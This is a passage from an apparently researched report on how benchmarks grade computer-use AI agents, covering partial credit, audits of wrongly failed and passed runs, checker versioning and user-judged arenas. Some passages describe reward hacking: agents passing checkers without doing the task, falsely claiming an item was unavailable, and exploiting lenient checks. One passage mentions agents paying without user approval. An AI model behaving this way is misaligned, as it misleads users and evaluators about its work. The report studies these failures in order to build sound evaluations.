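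The judge may not follow the rule that strictly, and it is unclear how many tasks allow this much freedom in the order of steps, because the annotators tried to remove such tasks. The annotators agreed closely on whether a step completed a sub-goal (a kappa of 0.94), but this doesn't resolve the uncertainty because they all used the same lists and the same rule.

The pattern of failures also doesn't show whether the agent or the judge was at fault. If sub-goals were spread evenly over the tasks, Opus 5 would have missed about 59% of the sub-goals in its unfinished tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol only 27%. Opus 5 may have got stuck early or given up, but a judge that failed to track progress when an agent changed the order could produce the same pattern.

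The 75.7% is therefore weak evidence that Opus 5 does worse work on these tasks than on OSWorld's. Opus 5 failed about 74 tasks, and it would take fairly little effort for people to open the files from those runs and grade them without regard to order. If many of the files were complete, the sequence or the judge would have caused those failures.

The sequence is more useful for diagnosis. For example, *OSWorld-Pro* shows that Claude Sonnet 5 spent an average of 39.8 steps on impossible sub-goals, while Opus 5 gave up after 9.5, a difference that a final-state check can't show.

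### One early mistake

When steps depend on one another, evaluation designers also have to decide how much to deduct for a single error. Suppose two agents attempt the six-part expense claim. Agent A misreads the total, then correctly converts the wrong figure, enters it in the form, attaches the receipts and submits the claim. Agent B does everything right but never submits the claim.

| Scoring method | Agent A | Agent B |
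|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 |
| Correct values, ignoring dependencies | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct values, with dependencies | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Each error charged once | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A's total, conversion and form are all wrong when checked against the correct values. A gets credit for the staff number and the receipts, and for the submission only if the grader ignores that the form was wrong. If the grader instead deducts for each error only once, A loses just the point for G1, because it handled the wrong figure correctly from then on.

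The two approaches compare the agent's work with different things. Let $y_i$ be the agent's result for sub-goal $i$, $f_i$ the correct way to work it out from earlier results, $y_{\text{pa}(i)}$ the agent's own earlier results and $y^*_{\text{pa}(i)}$ the correct ones. The agent earns credit if

$$y_i = f_i\big(y^*_{\text{pa}(i)}\big) \;\text{ (correct values)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad y_i = f_i\big(y_{\text{pa}(i)}\big) \;\text{ (charged once)}$$

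Suppose the receipt is the Airbnb one for \$2,353.99, and A leaves out the taxes and reads \$2,106.61. At 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, the correct claim is HK\$18,361.12. A grading program that penalizes each error only once, as mathematics teachers often do when marking exams, would accept HK\$16,431.56 for the conversion and the form, because that is A's figure converted correctly.

The user is much better off with B's draft, which needs one click, than with A's submitted claim, which is HK\$1,929.56 short. A benchmark that measures how useful an agent is should therefore use the correct values, with dependencies. Penalizing each error only once would be a particularly bad way to reward agents in training, because it would favor submitting a wrong claim over leaving a correct draft.

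The score of 9 is more informative for a developer because it shows that A can convert currencies, fill in forms and submit claims, and needs help only with reading receipts. The score of 2 makes A look incompetent at almost everything. Reporting both scores is better, because the difference between them shows how much an early error affected later steps. The difference is 7 points for A and zero for B.

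In Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier, the process score penalizes an error once and does not penalize later steps that follow from it. In one of their examples, the user asks for the members of two boy bands and the net worth of the member with the longest last name. The agent chooses Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It loses points for the wrong choice but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth. Such a run still fails on the separate outcome score because the final answer is about the wrong person.

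The rule is to grade each criterion by whether the agent's actions were reasonable given the information it had at that step. The rule is fair only until the agent sees evidence of its mistake. If A later opens the bank record, sees a charge of \$2,353.99 and submits the lower figure anyway, it has made a new error and should lose more points. Deciding what was reasonable also takes more judgment than comparing two numbers. In the team's tests, two people agreed less about process than about outcome (a kappa of 0.45 compared with 0.57).

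### If the organic blueberries are sold out

In other tasks, the right sub-goals depend on what the agent finds. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, the agent must buy organic blueberries or, if they are unavailable, non-organic ones. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for finding out whether the shop has organic blueberries and 4 points for each purchase. An agent that correctly buys the organic ones would earn only 5 of 9 points, or 56%, because a correct run includes only one of the two purchases.

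The Universal Verifier marks such criteria as conditional and leaves out any whose condition wasn't met. Their points count toward neither the agent's score nor the maximum, so the agent earns 5 of 5.

The conditional rule can determine whether an agent passes. In one task, the user wants the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi, or a note that no flights are available. The rubric gives 2 points for the search, 7 for establishing whether there are flights and 4 for the price. There were flights, and the agent earned 10 of 13 points, including 1 of the 4 for the price. If there had been none, the rule would have excluded the price points, and an agent that correctly reported that there were no flights would have earned 9 of 9. Without the rule, the same agent would have earned 9 of 13, or 69%, and failed the 80% process threshold.

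The condition has to depend on the facts, not the agent's account of them. Otherwise, an agent could skip the organic blueberries by claiming that they were sold out. The Universal Verifier looks for evidence in the screenshots, but these may be inconclusive if the agent never opened the right page. On a self-hosted copy of the shop, the author controls the stock and so knows whether organic blueberries were available. The author can also run the task once with them in stock and once without, to see whether the agent responds to the difference.

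Sometimes the agent can choose between methods. If a user asks it to send a colleague a report, for example, either an attachment or a shared link may be acceptable. The grader should score each method separately and use the higher score. It shouldn't add credit from both, because an agent that partly completes each one still hasn't delivered the report. CRAB's graph can't directly express this choice because a task succeeds only when every node passes. The task designer would have to write a single node that accepts either method.

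### When the route matters

A useful test for whether to grade the order of two steps is whether the user would object if the agent reached the same final state with the steps reversed. If a user asks for a backup before a software update, both will exist at the end even if the agent made the backup after the update, when it is much less useful. A program can check this by comparing the times of the two events, leaving the order of the other steps free.

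The timing of permission also matters. Rosset and colleagues penalize an agent that completes a transaction without the user's approval. The order confirmation looks the same whether the agent asked before paying, asked afterwards or didn't ask at all, so the grader needs a record of whether and when the user agreed.

Whether an answer can be trusted can also depend on how the agent reached it. In another example, the user asks for the highest-ranked ice hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference, and the agent looks at only one of the conference's two divisions. The Universal Verifier counts this as an error because the agent hadn't seen enough to know the answer. A checker that compared only the final answer would pass the agent if the best team happened to be in the division the agent looked at.

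Occasionally the user dictates the actions themselves. In 25 of the 416 tasks in *OS-MAP*, the agent carries out individual clicks and keystrokes and does no planning of its own. A grader can reasonably compare the agent's actions with the ones requested in these tasks, because the user asked for nothing else.

Other route checks can be replaced with a check of the result. One task in Chai and colleagues asks the agent to search a shopping app for a flashlight, filter the results by price and add the first item to the wish list. The grading program checks whether the agent clicked inside the first item's box. It would be safer to record which product came first and then look for it in the wish list, since the user wants that flashlight saved, however the agent does it.

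## Testing the benchmark for wrong verdicts

A checker for the flashlight task can seem correct until an agent saves the right flashlight in a way the checker's author never tried. Even then the author may not notice the error, because a wrong fail looks the same as a correct one in a table of results. Benchmark authors therefore have to search for wrong verdicts, first in results they prepare themselves and then in runs by real agents.

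### Quality control in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that every task in its benchmark went through three rounds of testing. In the first, a coding agent (an AI system that writes software) wrote unit tests, small programs that apply the task's scoring rules to the expected ways of completing it. Unit tests catch plain bugs with little effort, but they cover only the approaches somebody has already thought of.

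In the second round, two people independently do the whole task. They confirm that the instruction and the machine provide everything they need, that the scoring rules match what the user wants, and that the sub-goals cover the main work. At a median of 1.6 hours per task, the two people need roughly 350 hours for the 108 tasks, not counting those the lab rejected. The second person helps because two careful people may finish with different results. If both results are reasonable, either the instruction is ambiguous or the checker has to accept both.

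Finally, several of the strongest available agents attempt the task, and reviewers read their trajectories. Agents sometimes work in ways that few people would, such as writing a script to edit a file, so they can reveal valid routes and loopholes that the human testers missed. If there is a disagreement at any stage, the lab revises the task or its scoring rules, and it removes tasks that remain impossible or ambiguous.

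The lab's reviewers look for false negatives, which are acceptable results that lost points, for instance because of harmless formatting differences. They search separately for reward hacking, which means earning points without doing what the user asked. Coding agents help here by writing tests designed to fool the checker. For the walking-route task, such a test could submit a driving route through the right places.

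Fixing one kind of wrong verdict can cause the other. If the author loosens the route check to accept a small detour, it may accept the driving route again, and a new condition against driving routes may reject a walk along an unmapped footpath. The author should therefore keep every test case and rerun them all after each change.

Some of the tests should come from outsiders. When Kadu and colleagues tried to fool their own grading system, EnvOS, it accepted none of the 26 corrupted run records that testers had designed from the written rules. But it caught only 25 of the 39 records that an outside AI model had corrupted, while simple checks of the event logs caught 4.

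### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collects precautions like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. Task validity means that an agent can do a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the agent gets a pass if and only if it did the task. The third part covers reporting, including known flaws and statistical uncertainty.

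Most of the items are practical. For example, benchmark developers should clear away anything left over from an earlier task, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and write a program that solves each task to prove it can be done. They should also investigate odd results in trial runs. If agents fail the easy tasks, those tasks may be broken, and if agents pass only the hard ones, the hard ones may have a shortcut.

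Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The team then measured how much some of these flaws affected scores, and did the same for flaws in a benchmark called CVE-Bench.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline part | Serve customers | Doing nothing passes the impossible requests | An idle agent scores 38% |
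| SWE-Lancer | Paid programming jobs | Agents can reach the grading files | A score of 100% is possible without doing any job |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | The test inputs are too much alike | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | Attack test websites | One check counts an attempt as a success | 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena | Use mock websites | Some checks accept irrelevant or empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
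| OSWorld, Chrome part | Use a browser | Live websites have changed | 28 points too low |

These are the most striking flaws the team found, so they don't indicate how large errors usually are. But some would have been very easy to catch. The idle agent on τ-bench beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Every benchmark's tests should include an idle agent and one that declares every task impossible, since both take almost no effort to run.

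Website changes had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks (28.3%). The agent tested, UI-TARS, would have lost 28 points only if it would have passed all 13 had they worked, so the 28-point figure is better read as the most that the changes could have lowered its Chrome score. Across all 361 OSWorld tasks, the same 13 are worth at most 3.6 points.

### An audit of 150 failed runs

The checklist can identify flaws, but estimating how often verdicts are wrong requires a sample of real runs. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong and colleagues examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They took 93 from AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues' collection of web runs, and 57 from three agents' runs on OSWorld-Verified. They chose about the same number of runs from each agent within each web benchmark, and spread the OSWorld runs across applications. They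 had set aside eight of an initial 158 runs to practice the labeling rules.

Each run received one of four labels:

- **genuine failure**, if the agent didn't do the task;
- **false negative**, if the agent did the task and the checker rejected it;
- **broken task**, if the task was impossible, its reference answer was out of date or the environment blocked the agent;
- **unclear**, if the record couldn't settle the question.

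GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently labeled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then independently labeled 104 of them, made up of all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure and 30 on which they had agreed. If the two groups agreed on a run, their label was final; otherwise, a majority vote decided. For the other 46 runs, the final label is the one both models chose.

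Of the failing verdicts, 15.3% were wrong. False negatives made up 10.7% of the runs and broken tasks 4.7%. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals by the Wilson method, which suits small samples. The intervals for single benchmarks were calculated for this report from the counts.

| Benchmark | Runs | Genuine failures | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts | 95% interval |
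|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% | 10% to 29% |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% | 10% to 42% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% | 5% to 32% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% | 0% to 14% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% | 10% to 42% |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% | 10% to 22% |

The benchmarks had different faults. WebArena rejected correct answers, such as a list of five book recommendations from a forum. AssistantBench sends agents to the open web, where one agent looking for a restaurant encountered a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task involves the battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery information.

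WorkArena's clean record looks impressive, and its checkers do read the business platform's own records. But 24 runs are very few. When an auditor finds no errors in $n$ runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is

$$\frac{3.84}{n + 3.84}$$

For 24 runs, the limit is about 14%, so WorkArena's true error rate could be close to the average of the other benchmarks. Lowering the limit to 2% would take about 190 runs without an error.

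The overall rate of 15.3% also depends on the mix of runs. More than a third of them came from OSWorld, and an audit with more runs from WorkArena would probably have found a lower rate.

### How far the raters agreed

The interval of 10% to 22% accounts only for random variation in which runs were chosen. It doesn't account for differences between raters, which were large on the 104 runs that everyone labeled. Claude Sonnet marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each marked 13.5%, and the other human group marked 20.2%.

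The two models agreed on the type of verdict in 92.7% of all 150 runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. The human groups agreed in 85.6% of the runs they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.59. Agreement between a model and a human group was much lower, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.32. The runs that people reviewed include every disagreement between the models, so agreement on ordinary runs should be higher. Still, 46 of the final labels come from the models alone, which is a weakness.

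Dong and colleagues also had the models label the runs again without screenshots. GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude 13, and agreement between them fell to a kappa of 0.60. GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. A benchmark that doesn't keep screenshots will therefore tend to look more accurate than it is, because auditors can't show that the agent succeeded in some of the runs marked as failures.

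Raters agreed even less on why an agent had failed. The models' kappa for the cause was only 0.41, so the following breakdown is tentative. Of the 122 genuine failures, 39.3% came from poor checking of results, 35.2% from poor planning and 13.9% from poor execution of actions. The most common single problem was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

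Written rules for changing a verdict should help raters agree. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a review of failed runs on a smaller version of WebArena, allows a correction only if the agent demonstrably did the task and the checker rejected it because of a documented flaw, such as an overly strict text match. Incomplete answers and actions that the agent planned but never carried out still count as failures. The rules rank the evidence in this order: the state of the website, screenshots, the results of the agent's actions, its final answer and its own notes. The notes can't override the other evidence. Each correction cites the rule and the evidence so that others can dispute it.

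### Looking for wrong passes

Auditing failed runs can only raise scores. Finding runs that were wrongly passed requires checking the passes too, which a few studies have done.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, reviewed every run that OSWorld-Verified's checkers had passed, about 200 of them by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no false positives. By the formula above, this puts the false-positive rate for that agent below about 2%. The checkers could still be too lenient. For example, the zoom checker that accepts 10% gives correct verdicts as long as every agent that passes has chosen a sensible zoom. An agent rewarded in training for passing OSWorld's checks might find the loophole, so the audit would have to be repeated for that agent.

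The six experts who labeled runs for Lù and colleagues found many more wrong passes on web benchmarks, rejecting about 16% of the runs that the benchmarks' own checkers had passed. The rate was 21% for WebArena, 15% for VisualWebArena, zero for WorkArena's basic tasks and 75% for AssistantBench, although the AssistantBench figure could come from as few as four passes. WebArena therefore has both wrong passes and wrong failures. The wrong passes are consistent with the overly generous checks that Zhu and colleagues found there.

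It takes less work to have a model grade every run and then examine only the runs where its verdict differs from the benchmark's. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 814 runs on OSWorld, WebArena and the phone benchmark AndroidWorld. The verifier contradicted 81 of the official verdicts. A second model from a different family then judged those 81 runs without seeing either verdict. It supported the verifier in 51 cases, supported the benchmark in 20 and was unsure in 10. On OSWorld alone, it supported the verifier in 37 of 57 cases.

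This reduces the number of runs to review by 90%, but it misses errors that the verifier shares with the benchmark. Agreement between two models is also not enough reason to change a verdict. When a third model judged the same cases, it supported the verifier in only 34 of the 51 on which it reached a decision. The flagged cases are best used as a list for humans to review. Mixing in some unflagged passes and fails and hiding the original verdicts would keep reviewers from guessing which answer the auditor expects.

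### What wrong verdicts do to a score

A reader can use such audits to estimate how far a published score might be off. Let $p$ be the published pass rate, $q$ the share of passes that are wrong and $f$ the share of fails that are false negatives. The corrected pass rate is

$$s = p\,(1 - q) + (1 - p)\,f$$

Broken tasks don't belong in $f$, because the agent didn't do them. Removing them from the total is fairer. For OSWorld in the 150-run audit, $f$ is therefore 8 of 57, or 14%, instead of the 17.5% of verdicts that were wrong.

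Suppose that $q$ is zero, as Cui and colleagues found, and that $f$ is 14%. An agent with a published score of 86% is marked as failing 14% of its tasks, and correcting the wrong verdicts among them adds about 2 points. An agent with a score of 20% is marked as failing 80% of its tasks, so the same error rate adds about 11 points. The corrected scores are 88% and 31%, which narrows the gap between the agents from 66 points to 57. Because the estimate of $f$ is based on only eight false negatives, the true value could be anywhere from 7% to 25%, and the correction for the weaker agent anywhere from 6 to 20 points.

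This calculation assumes that $f$ is the same for both agents, and it need not be. Only a run that succeeded can be a false negative, so an agent that rarely succeeds has few of them among its many fails. On the other hand, an agent that often uses unexpected routes may have more. Other audits of OSWorld-Verified suggest that $f$ varies considerably:

| Agent | Published score | False negatives among fails | Corrected score |
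|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reviewed by Cui and colleagues | 55.9% | 21% | about 65% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, reviewed by Cui and colleagues | 22.4% | roughly 7% to 11% | about 28% to 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reviewed by Sun and colleagues | 44.3% | at least 9% | at least 49% |

The figures for Claude come from two reviewers who found 37 and 35 false negatives and agreed on 34. The figures for UI-TARS are a range because they are calculated from published precision and recall figures that don't match exactly. Some of the false negatives are debatable. In one, a user asked for a new column in a table that filled columns A and B, and the agent put it in column D. The checker looked only in column C, so it marked the task as failed. Cui and colleagues count this as a success, but the empty column would annoy many users.

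Grading errors can change the ranking of agents if they affect some agents more than others. On WebArena, the official checkers gave an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL a score of 29.5% and one built on GPT-4o 25.6%. Lù and colleagues' experts gave them 33.3% and 42.3%, respectively, which reversed their order. The checkers also understated the Claude agent's score by 24 points, but understated the score of an agent built on Llama 3.3 by only 4. Applying the same correction to every agent would not fix these scores, so anyone who wants to compare two agents closely should audit runs by both.

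The same experts' labels show how wrong passes and wrong failures can partly cancel out in a benchmark's score. Across all the web benchmarks, about 27% of the runs were successful. At their reported precision and recall, the checkers would have passed about 18%. They would have wrongly passed about 3% of all runs and wrongly failed about 12%, so the score would have been 9 points too low even though about 15% of the verdicts were wrong.

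### OSWorld's errors and repairs

Inspecting the tasks themselves can also reveal errors. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers went through all of OSWorld's tasks, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. Based on the cases where they agreed, they estimate that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors, which they consider normal for an AI benchmark. Examples include the car-hire and zoom tasks.

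This 10% is a share of tasks, while the 17.5% in the 150-run audit is a share of failed runs, so the two figures are compatible. The difference matters most for strong agents. An agent that scores 86% on OSWorld fails about 50 of its 361 tasks. If 14% of those failures are false negatives, 7 of them are wrong. If all of the roughly 36 tasks with serious errors were impossible to pass, they would account for most of the 50 failures. The true number is probably in between, since some serious errors are lax checkers, which pass runs that should fail. As scores approach the top, benchmark errors may cause a larger share of the remaining failures, and the best way to find out is to read all 50 failed runs.

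XLANG Lab has repaired many of OSWorld's errors, which makes new verdicts more accurate but also makes old scores less comparable with new ones. The July 2025 revision changed most of the instructions and checkers, and according to Epoch AI, the lab has since changed more than 10% of the instructions again. If 36 tasks changed and a third of them went from fail to pass, an agent's score would rise by 3.3 points without any improvement in the agent. Epoch AI calls continued revision "highly atypical" for a benchmark that isn't designed to change over time.

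Recent reports often call the revised benchmark simply "OSWorld", so readers may not notice that it has changed. A score from 2024 and one from 2026 can appear in the same chart under the same label.

Leaving the errors in place isn't a good solution either, because developers then fix them privately. For its WebArena results, *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, corrected 71 tasks and used a different grading method that was stricter about irrelevant text and more tolerant of harmless variations. These changes may well be improvements, but the score can't be compared directly with anyone else's.

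### Versioning the task, environment and checker together

Dong and colleagues recommend versioning tasks, environments and checkers together and retiring outdated tasks. The three have to change together because a verdict depends on all of them. If an author rewrites an instruction to ask for three addresses and an evaluator still has the checker that expects five, the checker will fail a correct run. EnvOS prevents such mismatches by linking each task's starting state, instruction, planned change and grading program in one file.

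For OSWorld 2.0's expense claim, an entry in such a record might look like this (the details are invented):

```
release       2.2
task          expense claim, revision 4
instruction   unchanged since 2.1
environment   machine image 7, website copies 12, starting data 3
checker       revision 6, with judge model and prompt
change        accepts the hotel dates in either date format
effect        3 of 40 stored runs go from fail to pass
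```

With this record, a reader can tell what changed and how much it matters. WebArena Verified already keeps its tasks, answers and data under version control, and *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) chose it over the original WebArena partly for that reason.

Benchmark maintainers can then publish error reports as they arrive and make the repairs together in a new release, perhaps once or twice a year. Scores remain comparable until the next release, and anyone can leave out the tasks with reported errors and say that they did.

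The cost of a new release depends on what changed. If only a checker changed, the maintainers can regrade old runs, provided they kept the final files and website data. If the instruction or the environment changed, the agent has to attempt the task again. The best OSWorld 2.0 configuration in June 2026 cost \$72 per task, so repeating 10 changed tasks would cost about \$720, compared with \$7,800 for the whole benchmark. Running a few well-known agents on both releases would show how much the repairs alone change the scores.

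Some older models will no longer be available to rerun. Their scores can still be compared on the tasks that didn't change, but only if the original evaluators published a result for every task.

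## What a score says about real computer use

A benchmark with careful version records and no grading errors could still be a poor guide to how useful an agent is. Its tasks may test a different skill from the one its name suggests, or be unlike the requests people really make.

### Scripts in place of the interface

Epoch AI found that agents can do almost half of OSWorld with little or no clicking, though the benchmark is known as a test of working through a screen. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In one, a word processor has frozen and the user asks the agent to force it to quit from the command line. In another, the user wants to install an extension in the code editor VS Code, which takes one command or a few clicks.

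In a further 30% of tasks, a Python script can replace much of the interface work. In one, the user wants every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet filled with the value from the cell above. The agent has to look at the screen to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a few lines of code can do the rest. Removing the agent's code tools doesn't fully prevent this. Epoch's reviewers saw agents without such tools download packages for editing spreadsheets, presumably by using a terminal on the screen.

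An agent's total score therefore leaves its skill with the interface uncertain. If it passes a share $s$ of all tasks, its pass rate on the 55% that depend on the interface is at least

$$\frac{s - 0.45}{0.55}$$

An agent that scores 60% might have passed 60% of the scriptable tasks and 60% of the others, or every scriptable task and only 27% of the others.

The same uncertainty affects newer benchmarks. In the tests for *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its budget on code, files and APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange data). Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and 37% on the graphical interface. The two models completed almost the same share of tasks when Opus worked one action at a time. According to XLANG Lab, GPT-5.5 did best on tasks with structured data behind them and was weaker when a constraint appeared only on the screen. These results come from one run per model,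 so they aren't firm findings about the models.

People disagree about whether any of this is a problem. One view is that only the outcome matters, since the user wanted the blank cells filled and a script fills them as well as a mouse does. OSWorld grades tasks this way, and Epoch considers the terminal tasks appropriate in a benchmark of computer use in the broad sense.

The other view is that a test of interface use should require it, because a lot of software can't be operated any other way. An old reimbursement portal may have no API, so an agent that excels at scripting would be of little use there. XLANG Lab takes this side when it compares OSWorld 2.0 with Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark in which only 34% of the public tasks list graphical software as the main tool. The lab wanted its own benchmark to focus on operating the interface, though GPT-5.5's 78% suggests that it only partly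 succeeded.

Whether to allow scripts depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone with a backlog of spreadsheets should care about the outcome, while someone with an old portal needs evidence that the agent can operate its interface. Banning scripts on every task would serve neither reader very well, since a good assistant would use a script where it helps. It's better to let the agent choose its tools, include enough tasks that can only be completed through the interface, and report the scores on those tasks separately.

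XLANG Lab did something similar for ten kinds of difficulty. Reviewers labeled a run "handled" if the agent dealt with the difficulty, "blocked" if the agent failed because of it, and "untested" if the agent never reached it or took a shortcut past it. An agent that takes a shortcut can still earn points, but the "untested" label makes clear that they aren't evidence of the skill. The *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* (2025) also reports accuracy and tool use in separate columns.

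### OSWorld-Verified in August 2026

Developers normally get on the official OSWorld-Verified list by letting the benchmark's team run their agent. Trusted institutions can submit their own monitoring data and trajectories instead, as Xie and colleagues explain on the project's website. The table shows the leading entries and, for comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the benchmark team's workbook updated on 7 August 2026. All entries had a limit of 100 steps.

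| Agent | Success rate | Separate channel for code | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | yes | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | no | 1 |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% | yes | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | no | 1 |
| Coasty CUA v1 | 82.8% | yes | 1 |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | yes | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 80.7% | no | 1 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | no | 2 |
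| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | no | 1 |

The list settles one doubt about *OSWorld-Pro*, since the 83.4% that its abstract gives for Opus 5 does belong to that model.

Scripts can no longer explain most of the top score, which is now 90.2%. By the formula above, the leading agent must have passed at least 82% of the tasks that depend on the interface. This assumes that Epoch sorted the tasks correctly, but newer agents may have found ways to script tasks that Epoch thought needed clicking. Still, the best agents can do most short office chores on a Linux desktop. Their scores are well above the 72% that college students achieved on the original version in 2024.

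Harder tests from the same months gave much lower scores. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, completed only about a fifth of OSWorld 2.0. Task length explains part of the difference, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of even the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. Newer models have passed 45% on the whole benchmark.

The Remote Labor Index moves further from OSWorld's tasks by using real freelance projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis. People compare the agent's result with a paid professional's work. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of the projects, and Opus 4.8 did so on 8.3%. The same two models scored 86.0% and 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. The low scores don't invalidate the high ones, because an agent may fail an architecture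 project for reasons unrelated to menus and buttons. But they do show that the steps OSWorld tests are only a small part of a freelancer's job.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but they point out that the tasks, including the freelance projects, are well defined and fairly self-contained. Most jobs are messier, so a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could take over the whole profession.

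### Letting users set the tasks

Users write the requests in Computer Agent Arena, so its designers don't have to guess what people want (Wang, Wang et al., 2026). A user picks Windows or Ubuntu and chooses one of more than 600 prepared desktops, or adds their own files and websites. The user then types a request, and two anonymous agents attempt it at the same time on identical virtual machines. After watching both, the user picks the better one or declares a tie, and marks whether each did the task correctly. The site identifies the agents only after the user has submitted these judgments.

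The requests average about 17 words, and they are vaguer than those in fixed benchmarks and less likely to have a single right answer. The person who made each request also judges the result, so nobody has to write a checker or guess what the request means.

The team turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent $m$ a strength $\beta_m$. The chance that agent A beats agent B is

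$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta_A}}{e^{\beta_A} + e^{\beta_B}}$$

The published ratings express these strengths on the Elo scale used in chess. Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1167 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second with 1140. That 27-point gap means users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 about 54% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last of the 12 agents with 829 points, and users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to it about 88% of the time.

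Wang and colleagues report "striking ranking reversals" relative to fixed benchmarks. This is true of WebVoyager, which ranked Operator first, UI-TARS-1.5 second and Claude 3.7 Sonnet third. The Arena's leaderboard reverses that order. It differs much less from OSWorld, where only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5 trade places among the five agents the team compared.

The success rates support this. The next table compares official OSWorld-Verified results, under a 100-step limit, with the share of Arena runs that users marked as correct. Operator's OSWorld result is for its underlying model.

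| Agent | OSWorld-Verified | Correct in the Arena | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAct-1 | 59.9% | 41.8% | 1043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% | 52.0% | 1167 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 52.3% | 1140 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 34.8% | 38.5% | 1023 |
| Operator | 30.5% | 37.4% | 1064 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 5.0% | 15.9% | 895 |

Apart from CoAct-1, the agents rank in nearly the same order by success on OSWorld and in the Arena, and all of them did better in the Arena. So OSWorld was a reasonable predictor of which of these agents would satisfy users, and it didn't overstate how often they would. The users may have set easier tasks than OSWorld's, or judged the results more leniently than a checker would.

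CoAct-1, the agent in the table that combines screen control with code and other tools, is the exception. Its lead of more than 18 points over Claude Sonnet 4 on OSWorld became a deficit of about 10. CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, so the deficit could just about be due to chance, but the votes make a true lead as large as its OSWorld lead very unlikely. Wang and colleagues found that CoAct-1 often ran code where a few clicks would have worked better. It was competitive on technical tasks, especially with technically minded users.

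Part of the drop may also come from how people judged the runs. Errors in CoAct-1's tool calls didn't show up in the screen recording, and correct work done in code may have been just as hard to see. Someone who sees only three steps and a finished file has less reason to trust the file than someone who watched the agent make it. Being hard to trust is a disadvantage for an assistant, but a different problem from getting the task wrong.

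Correctness had the strongest influence on users' votes. When both agents were correct, users had no consistent preference for the faster one or the one with fewer steps. They tended to favor agents that asked one or two questions over those that asked none or many. This doesn't prove that asking helped, since agents that ask sensible questions may be better in other ways.

A fixed benchmark can give two agents the same tasks a year apart. The Arena gives up much of that repeatability in exchange for natural requests. It records each machine's software and setup, so another team could rerun a task, but the original user won't be there to judge the result. A new agent needs new votes, and its rating depends on which opponents it faces.

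People's time is the main constraint. The team collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after removing invalid submissions and very weak agents. With 12 agents there are 66 possible pairs, so each pair has about 33 votes on average. The Bradley–Terry model supplements these with each agent's results against other opponents. But confirming a 54% preference from direct comparisons alone, with the usual 80% chance of detecting it, would take about 1,300 votes for that one pair.

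The requests aren't entirely natural, either. Of the 1,058 users, 821 were paid participants whom the team had asked to come up with a task. They may ask for something that would make a good demonstration, whereas at work they might need help with a half-finished file before a deadline and have to use the result.

### Testing models on Epoch's own work

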